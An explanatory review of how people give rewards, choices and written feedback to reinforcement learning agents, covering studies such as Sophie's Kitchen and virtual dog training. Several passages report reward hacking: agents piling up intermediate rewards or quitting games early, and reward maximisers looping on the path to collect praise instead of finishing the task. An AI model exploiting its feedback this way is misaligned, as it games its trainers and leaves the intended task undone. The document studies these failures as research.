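# How people give feedback to reinforcement learning agents: written comments compared with scores and choices

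## Three ways of giving feedback, and how studies compare them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program or robot, called the agent, learns how to behave by trying things and receiving rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the sum of those numbers along a trajectory is the return. Many systems multiply later rewards by a discount factor so that they count for less. Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as high as possible.

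Suppose a robot has to cross a room to reach a door. It loses 1 point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the door, and loses 5 for driving over a wet carpet. Route A goes round the carpet in six steps, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. Route B goes over the carpet in four steps, for a return of 10 − 4 − 5 = 1. An agent that receives these rewards can learn to take route A without human help.

Writing a reward function by hand is hard outside simple test environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives household robots and city driving as cases where nobody knows exactly what the reward function should be. It also describes agents with badly designed reward functions, including some that piled up intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In reinforcement learning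 from human feedback, a person's judgements replace the hand-written rule. Researchers use those judgements to fit a reward model, which is an estimate of the reward function, and then train the agent against it. The person can judge a small sample of behaviour, and training can continue without them. Demonstrating the task is an older alternative, but it requires somebody who can do the task well, and people do not always demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

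### A score, a choice or a sentence

In the room example, a person who cares about the carpet can give feedback in three ways. With numerical feedback, they watch route B and press "bad", or give it 4 out of 10. With preference feedback, they watch both routes and pick A. With text feedback, they type something like "Good that you found the door, but keep off the wet carpet by the lamp."

One way to compare these channels is to count the answers each allows. A binary verdict has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. A choice between two trajectories has the same limit. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) use this limit as an argument for text. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible answers, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), people comparing two pieces of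 behaviour could also answer "same" or "can't tell", which raises the limit to two bits.

These are maximums, and people usually convey less. If someone presses "good" nine times out of ten, the average verdict carries only about 0.47 bits, because the answer is mostly predictable. This is a realistic worry, because *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a classification of feedback drawn from 141 papers, lists a lean towards positive ratings among the known biases. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) compares binary with scalar feedback and points out that binary feedback loses the intensity of a preference. Scores can record that intensity, but a person who gives the same route 6 today and 8 tomorrow loses much of the extra resolution.

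A written comment has no fixed limit on how much information it can carry. The sentence about the carpet contains a verdict on the ending, a complaint about the middle, a reason, and a landmark. Something has to interpret the sentence before the reward model can use it. A simple sentiment classifier, which reduces a message to −1, 0 or +1, might return 0 because the praise and the complaint cancel, and the information about the carpet would be lost. A large language model with a floor plan could mark the carpet as bad and the door as good, but it could also wrongly mark the lamp as bad. Any experiment on text feedback therefore tests both the person and the interpreter. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders methods by how much of a critique they keep, from systems that train on the full wording to systems that compress it into a single number. According to the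 survey, a model that keeps the full wording may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

### How choices become a reward model

A choice contains no number, so researchers need a rule that connects it to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic formula from 1952:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Here ≻ means "preferred to" and R is the return of a trajectory. If route A has a return of 4 and the other route has a return of 1, the formula predicts that people pick route A about 95% of the time. If the returns are equal, it predicts 50%. The formula allows for people mistakenly picking the trajectory with the lower return, and predicts that they do so more often when the two returns are close.

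To learn from choices, a computer starts with a guessed reward function, uses the formula to calculate how probable each recorded choice would be, and adjusts the guess to make the whole record as probable as it can. For example, if the current guess has the right values for the steps and the door but no penalty for the carpet, routes A and B have returns of 4 and 6, and the formula gives a 12% probability that a person would choose A. Adding a carpet penalty of 5 raises that probability to 95%.

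If people always pick A, though, the fitted penalty can grow without limit, because a larger penalty always makes the recorded choices more probable. If they pick A in 95 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting penalty is near 5. The estimated size of a reward difference therefore depends on how often people contradict themselves or each other. The formula also ignores anything common to both routes, so adding 100 points to each changes no prediction. A single choice also doesn't show why the person made it. Route A avoided the carpet, but it was also longer, so a reward model could learn that people like long routes. The formula's assumption that people compare returns is open to dispute, and *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that they compare regret instead, meaning the shortfall from the best available behaviour.

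A reward model is easier to fit to scores because the computer can adjust it until its predictions are as close as possible to the scores people gave.

Several designs combine these kinds of feedback. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people moved a slider between two trajectories to show which they preferred and how strongly. The slider improved learning considerably in a user study, although people found plain choices slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, did not find the slider more expressive. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) has people compare two trajectories along axes that they can name in their own words. In the room example, these might be speed or care for the floor. One reward model then learns a score for every axis, using the same formula. Results from such mixed designs provide little evidence about text or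 choices alone.

### The taxonomy, and a comparison without people

Metz and colleagues classify feedback along nine dimensions, including what the person intends, whether the feedback concerns one behaviour or several, and how many answers are possible. Scores and choices each fit clearly into this classification, but written comments fall into several categories, because a comment can evaluate ("that was bad"), instruct ("go round the carpet", which is imperative feedback) or describe ("wet carpets are bad").

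| Dimension | Numerical | Preference | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate | Evaluate | Evaluate, instruct or describe |
| What the person judges | One behaviour | Two behaviours side by side | One behaviour, several, or a general rule |
| Observed or imagined | Observed | Observed | Either |
| Level | A whole step or trajectory | A whole step or trajectory | Also single features, such as the carpet |
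| Possible answers | Two, or a short scale | Usually two | Practically unlimited |
| Route to a reward value | Direct | Direct | Through an interpreter |

The same work lists seven qualities of good feedback, including expressiveness, ease and precision, meaning that a person's answers stay stable when repeated. It predicts that comparisons of observed behaviour will be the most consistent form of feedback, and that choices will vary less than scores. This is plausible because people have fewer options and can see a reference, but the predictions come from a literature review, and only experiments on people can confirm them.

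A follow-up, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), compared six types of feedback, including ratings, pairwise choices, corrections and descriptions, in ten simulated environments that ranged from walking robots to motorway driving. No people took part, and programs generated all the feedback from the true reward function. Descriptive feedback generally did best, and other types matched or beat pairwise choices in many environments. For ratings, the programs sorted returns into ten bins of equal width. For choices, they compared the two rewards and dropped nearly equal pairs, which a person would find hardest to judge. A "description" was a wordless cluster of similar states and actions with its average true reward attached.

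The 2025 comparison shows that reward models can learn from many types of feedback when the labels are good. It does not show whether people produce labels that good. The researchers added noise, but at comparable levels for every type, so their results leave open whether people make more errors with one type of feedback than another. They call for studies with human subjects. Those studies will need to measure the reward model's accuracy and the agent's performance separately, because in the 2025 comparison, how closely a learned reward model correlated with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well the agent then performed.

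*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) has since compared simulated ratings with those of eight people, who rated the behaviour of simulated robots. The participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would rate similarly. Agents trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than those trained on simulated ones. This is encouraging for simulation, but eight people and one learning method are weak evidence for a general rule.

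### What the design of a study decides

To measure accuracy, an experimenter needs a target that the person knows and the agent does not. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues showed participants a path on a grid and hid it from the agent, so the researchers could check whether each label derived from the feedback was correct. *CRED* (2026), a study of how to select pairs for people to compare, also checked the reward learned from 25 participants against a known one. The researchers found a few outliers and suspected that some participants had not followed the task instructions. The drawback of an assigned target is that a person who misreads the instructions or prefers something else counts as inaccurate. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), users instead rated the trajectory that scored highest under the learned reward. Their satisfaction is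 closer to what a robot's owner cares about, but it can't be used to check whether individual labels are correct.

Experimenters must also choose between a live learner and recorded clips. People adapt their feedback to the policy they see, as the 2024 taxonomy notes, but they can do so only with a live agent. However, each teacher's feedback changes what a live agent does next, so no two teachers judge quite the same behaviour. Recorded clips let every teacher judge the same behaviour, but the agent never responds to the feedback. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), researchers used both arrangements. They paired 148 people with one of three live learning programs, and also ran the same programs on replayed messages that people had written to human learners in an earlier experiment.

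If each person gives every type of feedback, differences between harsh and lenient judges largely cancel out. But the first type may teach people something that helps them with the second, or tire them. The 2024 study of comparative language had five users begin with comparisons and five with language. This balances the order on average, but with so few people, a large carry-over effect could go unnoticed. Yu and colleagues avoided carry-over by collecting binary and scalar feedback from two separate groups of crowdworkers. *PREDILECT* (2024), which adds optional written reasons to choices, also used separate groups, of 20 people each. With groups of that size, one may happen to contain more careful judges.

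Order matters within a session too, because a mediocre route looks better after a crash. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* presented its 40 to 50 pairs in random order, which stops the effect from favouring particular pairs, but each answer can still be affected by what the person saw before it.

Instructions probably affect written comments more than they affect button presses. In the grid experiment, one participant without guidance told the agent to follow the grey path to the star, though the agent could see neither the path nor the star. Giving participants a short list of what the agent could understand made the resulting labels more accurate. Comments written under such rules are more constrained than those typed into an empty box, and may not count as free text. *PREDILECT* instead asked participants to leave the box blank when they were unsure of their reasons,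 so its written reasons come from the cases that people found easier to explain.

Comparing methods by number of queries overstates the efficiency of written feedback, because writing a reason takes longer than pressing a button. In two benchmark tasks, *PREDILECT* needed 200 queries where ordinary preference learning used 400, but those queries may not have taken half the time.

### Agreement and accuracy

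Self-agreement is how often one person gives the same feedback when shown the same behaviour again. Between-person agreement is how often different people give the same feedback on the same behaviour. Label accuracy is how often the labels derived from the feedback match the experimenter's target. A person who wrongly believes the carpet is dry may call route B good every time, which gives perfect self-agreement but inaccurate labels. If the camera angle hides the water, everybody may make that mistake. Low agreement between people need not involve any error, since some owners do not mind a wet carpet. For text, label accuracy reflects the interpreter's mistakes as well as the person's.

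Raw percentages of agreement mislead when one answer dominates. Chance-corrected agreement, of which Cohen's kappa is the common version, subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by answering independently at their usual rates:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each call 80% of clips good, they would be expected to agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of clips by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

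Correcting for chance agreement matters when a study compares scores with good-or-bad verdicts. Two people pressing buttons at random agree half the time on good or bad, but only one time in eleven on a 0 to 10 scale. Exact matching also understates agreement on scores, because it treats 7 and 8 as just as much of a disagreement as 7 and 1. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

Written comments often yield a set of marked places instead of one answer. Jaccard similarity compares two such sets by dividing the number of places they share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

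One reader of a comment marks floor squares 1, 2 and 3 as bad, and another marks squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their marks overlap on two of the five squares marked in all, so the similarity is 2/5 = 0.4.

Jaccard similarity does not correct for chance agreement. If two readers each mark nine squares on a ten-square floor, their similarity will be at least 0.8, regardless of the comment's content.

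## Teaching a virtual cook: people use rewards to give directions

To check whether a reward is accurate, you have to know what the person was rewarding. Programs that learn from scores usually treat a reward as feedback on something the agent has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested that assumption with a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which the player teaches an animated character to bake a cake. They found that many players also used rewards as guidance, to direct the agent's next action.

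### The game and its players

The agent is a character called Sophie, who stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Every attempt begins with five objects on the shelf: flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The agent can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. To finish, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, tip the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (Thomaz, 2006), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiment, lists one 28-action sequence that works. The game has around 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, lose the agent 1 point and send it back to the start.

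The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that state. The learning rate of 0.3 sets how much each correction changes the estimate, and 0.75 is the discount factor. The agent then picks at random among the actions with the highest estimates. Each correction passes value back only one step, so the agent may need many attempts before its early actions improve.

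Players contributed to the reward r by dragging the mouse up for a green, positive message or down for a red, negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. Sophie, the agent, kept acting while they decided. Players could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, which the researchers described as a way to tell Sophie "this is what I'm talking about". The learning program ignored these clicks and treated every reward alike. The researchers included the clicks only to find out what players had in mind. They told players that it was not possible to tell Sophie what to do, and described every message as feedback.

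Eighteen people played for as long as they thought necessary, and earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the cake the agent could then bake alone. On average they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average, though the ratings varied widely. Seventeen of them taught the task successfully. According to the MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, how long it took depended greatly on their strategy.

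A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some of the analysis covers only the 13 people who completed the whole task. This probably applies to the comparisons between early and late training, which need a full session. The results on overall use of rewards include the interrupted players.

### Rewarding an empty bowl

If players had meant their object rewards as feedback, they would have attached them to the object the agent had just used. But 8 of the 18 players gave that object fewer than half of their object rewards. Some of the other rewards could still have been late feedback, because the game did not wait for the player. Someone who meant to praise the agent for picking up the flour might have clicked when it was already using the eggs.

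Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked at a narrower case, in which the agent was facing the shelf and the player gave a positive reward to the bowl or tray while it stood there empty. Both objects start the game empty on the shelf. A bowl in that state has not yet contributed to the cake, so the player has no useful past step with it to praise. The useful steps, picking the bowl up or putting something in it, are still to come. Fifteen of the 18 players gave rewards of this kind, and for well over half of the players they made up a substantial share of all rewards to the bowl and tray.

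The researchers' conclusion that such a reward could only be guidance is slightly too strong. In interviews, some players said they had used object rewards to point out what the agent should or should not use next, but others said they never understood what these rewards meant to the agent. Some clicks on the bowl may have come from people trying out the controls. The design also encouraged pointing, because players had no other way to indicate an object, and "this is what I'm talking about" could easily refer to an object that the agent had not touched yet. The experiment is good evidence that people will use a reward as an instruction when they have no better way to give one, but it is harder to say how often they would do so with a different interface.

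An agent that mistakes guidance for feedback learns the wrong thing. Suppose it turns from the table to the shelf, and the player gives the empty bowl a reward of 1 to mean "take the bowl". If all estimates start at 0 and we ignore the game's small fixed penalty per step, the update raises the estimate for turning to the shelf to 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The estimate for picking up the bowl stays at 0, so the agent is no more likely to pick it up than before. The next time the agent is at the table in the same state, it will favour turning to the shelf again.

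Many players tried object rewards early in training but had largely stopped by the last quarter. In interviews, many said that these rewards did not seem to be working. They were right, because the program made no use of the objects. The decline therefore does not show that players lost interest in guiding the agent.

### Mostly praise, and more of it as training went on

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the agent was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' initial explanation that the agent earned more praise as it improved.

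They offered two explanations. The first was that people treated the agent as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several players said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. The second was that negative rewards seemed to have no effect. A person who says "no" expects the learner to stop or look sorry, but a Q-learning agent only adjusts its estimate of an action's value. Players may have concluded that the agent was ignoring them and stopped giving negative rewards. The first explanation calls for a separate way to encourage the agent, and the second calls for an agent that visibly reacts to criticism.

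Knox and Stone later confirmed this positive bias. The bias alone removes little information, because when 70% of rewards are positive, the sign of a reward still carries about 0.88 bits. The greater danger is that an agent that maximizes its total reward will learn to keep collecting praise instead of finishing the task. Experiments with virtual dogs later tested this problem directly.

Players also gave more rewards per action over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected them to tire of the job. The average over whole sessions was 0.77 rewards per action, with a standard deviation of 0.18, and by the third quarter many players were giving about one or more. In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. Many said the agent improved in sudden stages, which is a fair description of Q-learning, because the results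 of an update often become visible only when the agent starts again after a failure.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group whose agent failed to improve, so it can't show whether people were encouraged by the agent's progress or were getting used to the controls. Either way, the timing made the rewards less useful, because Q-learning gains more from early rewards than from late ones.

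### Giving guidance its own button

Thomaz and Breazeal later changed the game in ways that matched these findings, and described the follow-up experiments in *Teachable robots* (2008). The thesis reports that about 200 people took part in follow-up studies of modified versions.

In the guidance version, the left mouse button still gave rewards, but players could no longer attach them to objects. The right button drew a yellow square around an object, which meant "pay attention to this". Before each action, the agent waited 1.5 seconds for such a message. If one came, it chose at random among the available actions that involved that object. Otherwise it chose as before. At the start of the game, an empty-handed agent facing the shelf had seven possible actions: two turns and five objects to pick up. Right-clicking the bowl left only the action of picking it up, so the click amounted to an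 instruction even though players still could not name an action.

Thomaz first measured the effect under favourable conditions by training 20 agents herself, ten with guidance and ten without, on a simplified version of the task. She then compared ordinary players who had the guidance button with others who could only give feedback. The table gives the averages.

| | Expert, feedback only | Expert, with guidance | Ordinary players, feedback only | Ordinary players, with guidance |
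|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed to learn the task | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions needed | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

With guidance, the ordinary players' agents needed 49% fewer attempts and 55% fewer actions. All the differences in the table were statistically significant on one-tailed tests, which check only for an improvement. The agents also spent more of their time in states on a reasonably short route to a finished cake (72.4%, compared with 60.3% without guidance).

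Thomaz describes training with guidance as more successful because fewer attempts failed in total. Among ordinary players, however, the proportion of attempts that failed was higher with guidance, at about 81% compared with 66% without it, calculated by dividing the averages. Guidance reduced the number of successes the agent needed to learn the task from roughly ten to three. The lower total of failures matters for a real robot that might break something, but a single guided attempt was not necessarily safer.

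The comparison was also small, with only 28 ordinary players in all, judging from the statistical tests. Thomaz recruited more people for the guidance version and doesn't describe assigning players to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. Players with the guidance button also gave the agent more information than the others could. The gain may therefore come mainly from that extra information, and we can't tell from the experiment how much, if any, came from rewards becoming easier to interpret once guidance had its own button.

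In another version, the agent looked back and forth between objects before acting when it had several equally good choices. Compared with players whose agent did not do this, these players gave less guidance when the agent had few options and more when it had many. People can apparently help where the agent needs it if the agent shows them where that is.

The other two changes addressed the positive bias. One gave players a separate channel for general encouragement. According to MacQuarrie's (2012) summary of the 2008 paper, this evened out the positive and negative rewards, which supports the idea that some of the praise in the first experiment was encouragement. The other change made the agent respond to a negative reward by reversing its last action where possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. Agents learned faster with this change, but that alone doesn't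 show that people had been holding back criticism because the agent ignored it. Undoing a mistake would help the agent even if people criticised it as often as before.

### Spoken criticism against spoken advice

People in the cake experiments gave feedback with a slider and a mouse, while those in *Newtonian Action Advice* (Krening, 2018) spoke to the agent. Twenty-four people each taught two agents, one through criticism and one through advice, to find an injured person in a maze and take him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. None of the participants was an expert in machine learning, and they included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Half taught the criticism agent first. Participants stopped teaching each agent when it was doing what they wanted or when they had had enough.

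People judged the criticism agent's latest action in their own words, such as "Good job" or "You're wasting time". Speech recognition software turned their words into text, and a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews labeled each comment positive or negative. A method called Policy Shaping then used the label as evidence of whether the action was right, rather than adding it to the reward.

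People could use only four words with the advice agent: "up", "down", "left" and "right". The agent immediately moved in the direction given and kept going that way for several steps before returning to its own choices. The name Newtonian Action Advice comes from this behaviour, which resembles a pushed object sliding until friction stops it. The agent also remembered the advice and followed it whenever it returned to the same place, unless the person gave new advice there.

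After using each agent, people rated it from 0 to 10 in a questionnaire. Krening and Feigh (2019), in the conference version of *Newtonian Action Advice*, report that people found the advice agent less frustrating (p = 0.005), more intelligent (p = 0.0001) and clearer about how it used their input (p = 0.00001). People also thought it did the task better, although that difference was less certain (p = 0.035). The advice agent collected more reward, took fewer steps per attempt and needed less training time. The number of spoken inputs did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). Krening and Feigh call the numbers statistically equal, but a test with 24 people could easily have missed a moderate difference.

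People could say anything to the criticism agent, but it did worse, perhaps because its classifier kept only whether each comment was positive or negative. A choice among four directions carries up to two bits, twice as much as a positive or negative verdict, and software can recognise four short words much more reliably than open speech. The result is therefore little evidence of how an agent would perform with a modern language model that could use the whole sentence.

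The agents also differed in how soon people could see a response. A person who said "right" saw the agent go right immediately, while a person who said "bad" might see no change for some time. In a separate analysis of what the participants wrote, Krening and Feigh traced frustration mainly to feeling powerless, unclear choices by the agent, complicated instruction formats and delayed responses. Nobody mentioned training time or reward. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2021 follow-up, also reports that satisfaction in the earlier work was most closely tied to quick responses and obedience to advice. An agent that reacted visibly to criticism would probably have closed part of the gap, as the second explanation of the positive bias in Sophie's Kitchen would suggest.

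Krening and Feigh also ran both agents with a simulated teacher, which gave equivalent criticism and advice. An agent that received advice on 20% of steps learned faster than one that received criticism on 98% of them. When each piece of advice lasted for five steps, the agent sometimes ran into a wall and kept pushing against it, because the simulated teacher gave advice at random and was slow to correct it. Agents trained this way ended up worse than agents that followed each piece of advice for a single step. A person watching would have redirected the agent at once, so if the researchers had relied on the simulation, they might have discarded a setting that suits human teachers well.

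### Is it easier to say what to do?

In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) had ten people give an agent evaluative advice, which judges its last action, and ten others give informative advice, which recommends its next one. None had any knowledge of machine learning. The people who recommended actions were more accurate, gave more advice per attempt and went on helping for longer. They also rated their own accuracy higher and thought that the agent followed their advice better. The paper reports this pattern despite making a good argument that judging should be easier, since a judge only has to recognise a bad result, whereas an adviser has to know the right action in advance.

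The greater accuracy of recommendations is striking because they are harder to get right by chance. A random evaluation is right half the time, but a random choice among four actions is right only a quarter of the time if only one action is correct. Positive bias may explain part of the result, since praising a wrong action to encourage the agent counts as inaccurate, and nobody has yet observed a similar bias in recommendations. But the study used one simulated task and ten people per group, so a few careless evaluators could have lowered their group's average considerably. In a task where people can recognise success but don't know how to achieve it, such as balancing a complicated robot, I expect evaluations to be more accurate than recommendations.

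Session length can mean opposite things in the two studies. Bignold and colleagues found that advisers stayed longer than judges, and they treat a long session as a sign of willingness to help. Krening and Feigh's participants spent less time on the advice agent, but they had been told to stop once the agent was behaving as intended, so a short session could be a sign of success. The amounts of advice are also hard to compare, because one word to Krening's agent lasted for several steps, so people had less need to repeat themselves.

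### Talking to a robot dinosaur

Krening's participants had to keep to either criticism or four directions. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2009) gave people no script. Each participant talked to a robotic dinosaur while it chose toy buildings to knock down, and the researchers studied the emotional tone of their speech. People used intensely emotional voices without prompting. They changed what they said according to how well the robot had done so far, and they did not wait for it to finish an action before commenting.

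Each of these habits makes speech harder to turn into a reward. A transcript leaves out tone, so a delighted "good" and a weary one look the same. If people praise a robot more warmly after a run of failures, the same action will get different feedback at different points in a session. A researcher who measures how well a person's feedback agrees with itself will then find it less consistent, even though the person is being sensible.

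Comments made before an action is finished raise the same problem as the rewards for the empty bowl. Someone who shouts "no!" as the robot dinosaur leans towards the wrong building is trying to stop it. A program that applies the shout to the last completed action will penalise that action, even if it was correct. Typed messages give people more room to say which action they mean, and people who write freely to a learner also mix instructions with their judgements.

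## Training virtual dogs: rewards as signals or as incentives

Players in Sophie's Kitchen used some of their rewards to direct the agent's next action. A reward for the last action can also have two meanings. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for walking towards the house. The biscuit may be an incentive, which works because the dog wants more biscuits, or a signal that the owner expects the dog to interpret as meaning that walking towards the house is correct. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which meaning people intend when they train virtual dogs, and concluded that they mostly use rewards as signals. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had reported early versions of two of the experiments in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*.

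### Two kinds of learner

The researchers defined a learner for each hypothesis and asked which of them could learn from the feedback that people actually gave.

A reward-maximising learner tries to collect as much reward as it can. It values action a in state s at

Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for that action, f₁ and f₂ are the feedback for the next two actions, and γ is the discount factor. The learner assumes that it will later take the actions that earn the most, and it picks the action with the highest Q. The agent in Sophie's Kitchen learned this way.

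An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the policy its teacher wants:

P(π | feedback) ∝ P(π) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π) × …

Here π is a policy that the teacher might want, and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(π) is how plausible that policy seemed before any feedback. Each of the other terms is the probability that a teacher who wanted π would give that feedback for that action. In every state, the learner takes the action most likely to be correct.

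In the live experiments, the researchers modeled the probability of feedback f, on a scale from −1 to 1, as proportional to 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) after a correct action and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) after an incorrect one. The ratio of the two is e^(2f), so a reward of 1 multiplies the odds that the action was correct by about 7.4, a reward of 0.5 by about 2.7, and feedback of 0 leaves them unchanged. Krening's criticism agent treated spoken praise similarly.

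If a task involves only one choice, such as whether to press a lever, both learners repeat whatever the teacher rewarded. To tell the hypotheses apart, the researchers needed a task with several steps.

### The dog that never goes in

Suppose a dog is one step away from the doorstep of a house. Its owner gives it 1 for stepping forward onto the doorstep and −0.5 for stepping back. Entering the house earns another 1 and ends the task. The discount factor is 0.9. The dog can finish, or it can go back and forth for ever:

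Finishing: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Going back and forth: (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.9²) = 0.55 / 0.19 ≈ 2.9

The numerator is the value of one round trip, and dividing it by 0.19 adds the value of all the later ones. Because 2.9 is more than 1.9, a reward-maximising dog never enters the house. Ho and colleagues call such a round trip a positive reward cycle, meaning a series of steps that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain.

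The owner can stop this by raising the penalty, p, for stepping back. A dog on the doorstep gets a reward of 1 for entering the house. If it steps back once and then finishes, it gets −p + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.71 − p, so entering at once is better only if p is greater than 0.71. The owner could also keep the penalty at 0.5 and lower the reward for stepping forward to 0.75.

An action-signalling dog learns the task from the original rewards. It infers that forward is correct on both tiles and back is wrong, and it gains nothing by collecting the same signal again. People therefore have reason to avoid reward cycles, or to remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, if they mean their rewards as incentives but not if they mean them as signals.

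A loop with a net gain does not always trap the learner. With a penalty of 0.8, the dog would still gain 0.2 from each round trip before discounting, but it goes in. In a mathematical appendix, Ho and colleagues use a stricter definition that counts a loop only if it is worth more than following the target policy.

### Judging one step at a time

The researchers set their task on a three-by-three grid of squares. The dog started in the bottom left corner, and its house was in the top right. The correct route went up the left side and along the top, and the other four squares were garden.

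In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online each judged 24 single moves, which covered every possible move on the grid. A different dog made each move. Participants responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

In 2015, Ho and colleagues found that 36 of the 39 people had given a positive total to a six-step loop that took the dog three steps along the path and then back to the start through the garden. The loop's average total was +1.20. In these totals, a shock and a treat cancel out, but 16 of the 39 people thought a dog would rather have nothing than one of each. In the 2019 analysis, the researchers therefore counted a loop as positive only if it contained nothing but rewards or if that person's own answers about what dogs prefer implied that a dog would welcome it. Again, 36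 of the 39 had created at least one positive loop. When the researchers calculated how a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0.99 would respond to the feedback, they found loops for 38.

A general lean towards praise, like the one in Sophie's Kitchen, can't explain this, because the average response was −0.03. The labels on the slider made little difference. In a repeat with 80 people, half used a scale of physical rewards and punishments, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a scale of only scolding and praise. Cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the spoken one.

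The cycles came from two habits. Fifteen of the original 39 people broadly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, and punished steps into the garden. Ho and colleagues call this state training and suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the whole route, or expected it to be able to tell a path from a garden. Most of them had understood the goal, since only five left out the house when describing it.

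State training does not fit the action-signalling hypothesis well. A learner that treated these rewards as judgements of its actions would infer that both directions along the path were correct. The rewards make more sense as descriptive feedback that the path is good and the garden is bad. They still count against the incentive hypothesis, because a reward maximiser could earn reward in both directions. The 2015 paper reports that only one person gave feedback that looked designed for a reward maximiser.

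### A dog that improves whatever people do

People might stop giving loops a positive total as a learner improves. To test this, the researchers had 37 people train one dog over eight "game days". They had fixed the dog's moves in advance, so it improved regardless of the feedback and followed the route perfectly on days six and seven. On day eight, it walked the six-step loop. The loop's average total was +0.67, lower than before, but 24 of the 37 people still gave it a positive total.

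In a longer version with 41 people, the dog walked the loop after seven perfect days. The average total was then +0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), so it may have been zero. People still gave rewards for correct steps along the path, but smaller ones than at the start.

Ho and colleagues treat the remaining rewards as support for the signalling hypothesis, since people who wanted to remove the cycle could easily have made its total reward negative. The decline in rewards is harder to interpret, because an owner might reduce them either to wean a dog off treats or because a dog that already knows the route needs fewer signals. The dog had also been behaving perfectly for days, so people had little reason to worry about a cycle.

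### Teaching learners that respond

In the last three experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, spread across six learning programs. Two programs used action signalling and four maximised reward. Of those four, two planned ahead with a map of the grid and two learned by trial and error. Participants had ten game days of up to ten steps each, and the researchers told them that their bonus depended on how well the learner performed on its own afterwards.

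Action-signalling learners and reward maximisers both generally learned to stay on the path. The action-signalling learners usually went on to enter the house, while the reward maximisers mostly kept collecting rewards on the path. The difference in success at the whole task was statistically significant in all three experiments (p < 0.001 in each). People also had less success training reward maximisers that planned ahead than those that learned by trial and error. Planning made these learners better at finding and exploiting the cycles.

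People did not remove the cycles when learners exploited them. They gave reward maximisers about as much reward for intermediate steps as they gave action-signalling learners. In the experiment where learners made no random moves, people even gave reward maximisers slightly more for steps close to the house.

The researchers used simulated teachers to check that the reward maximisers could learn the task in the time available. These teachers gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards. All six programs learned the task from this feedback, including the two that used action signalling. Workable incentives therefore existed, but most people didn't find them.

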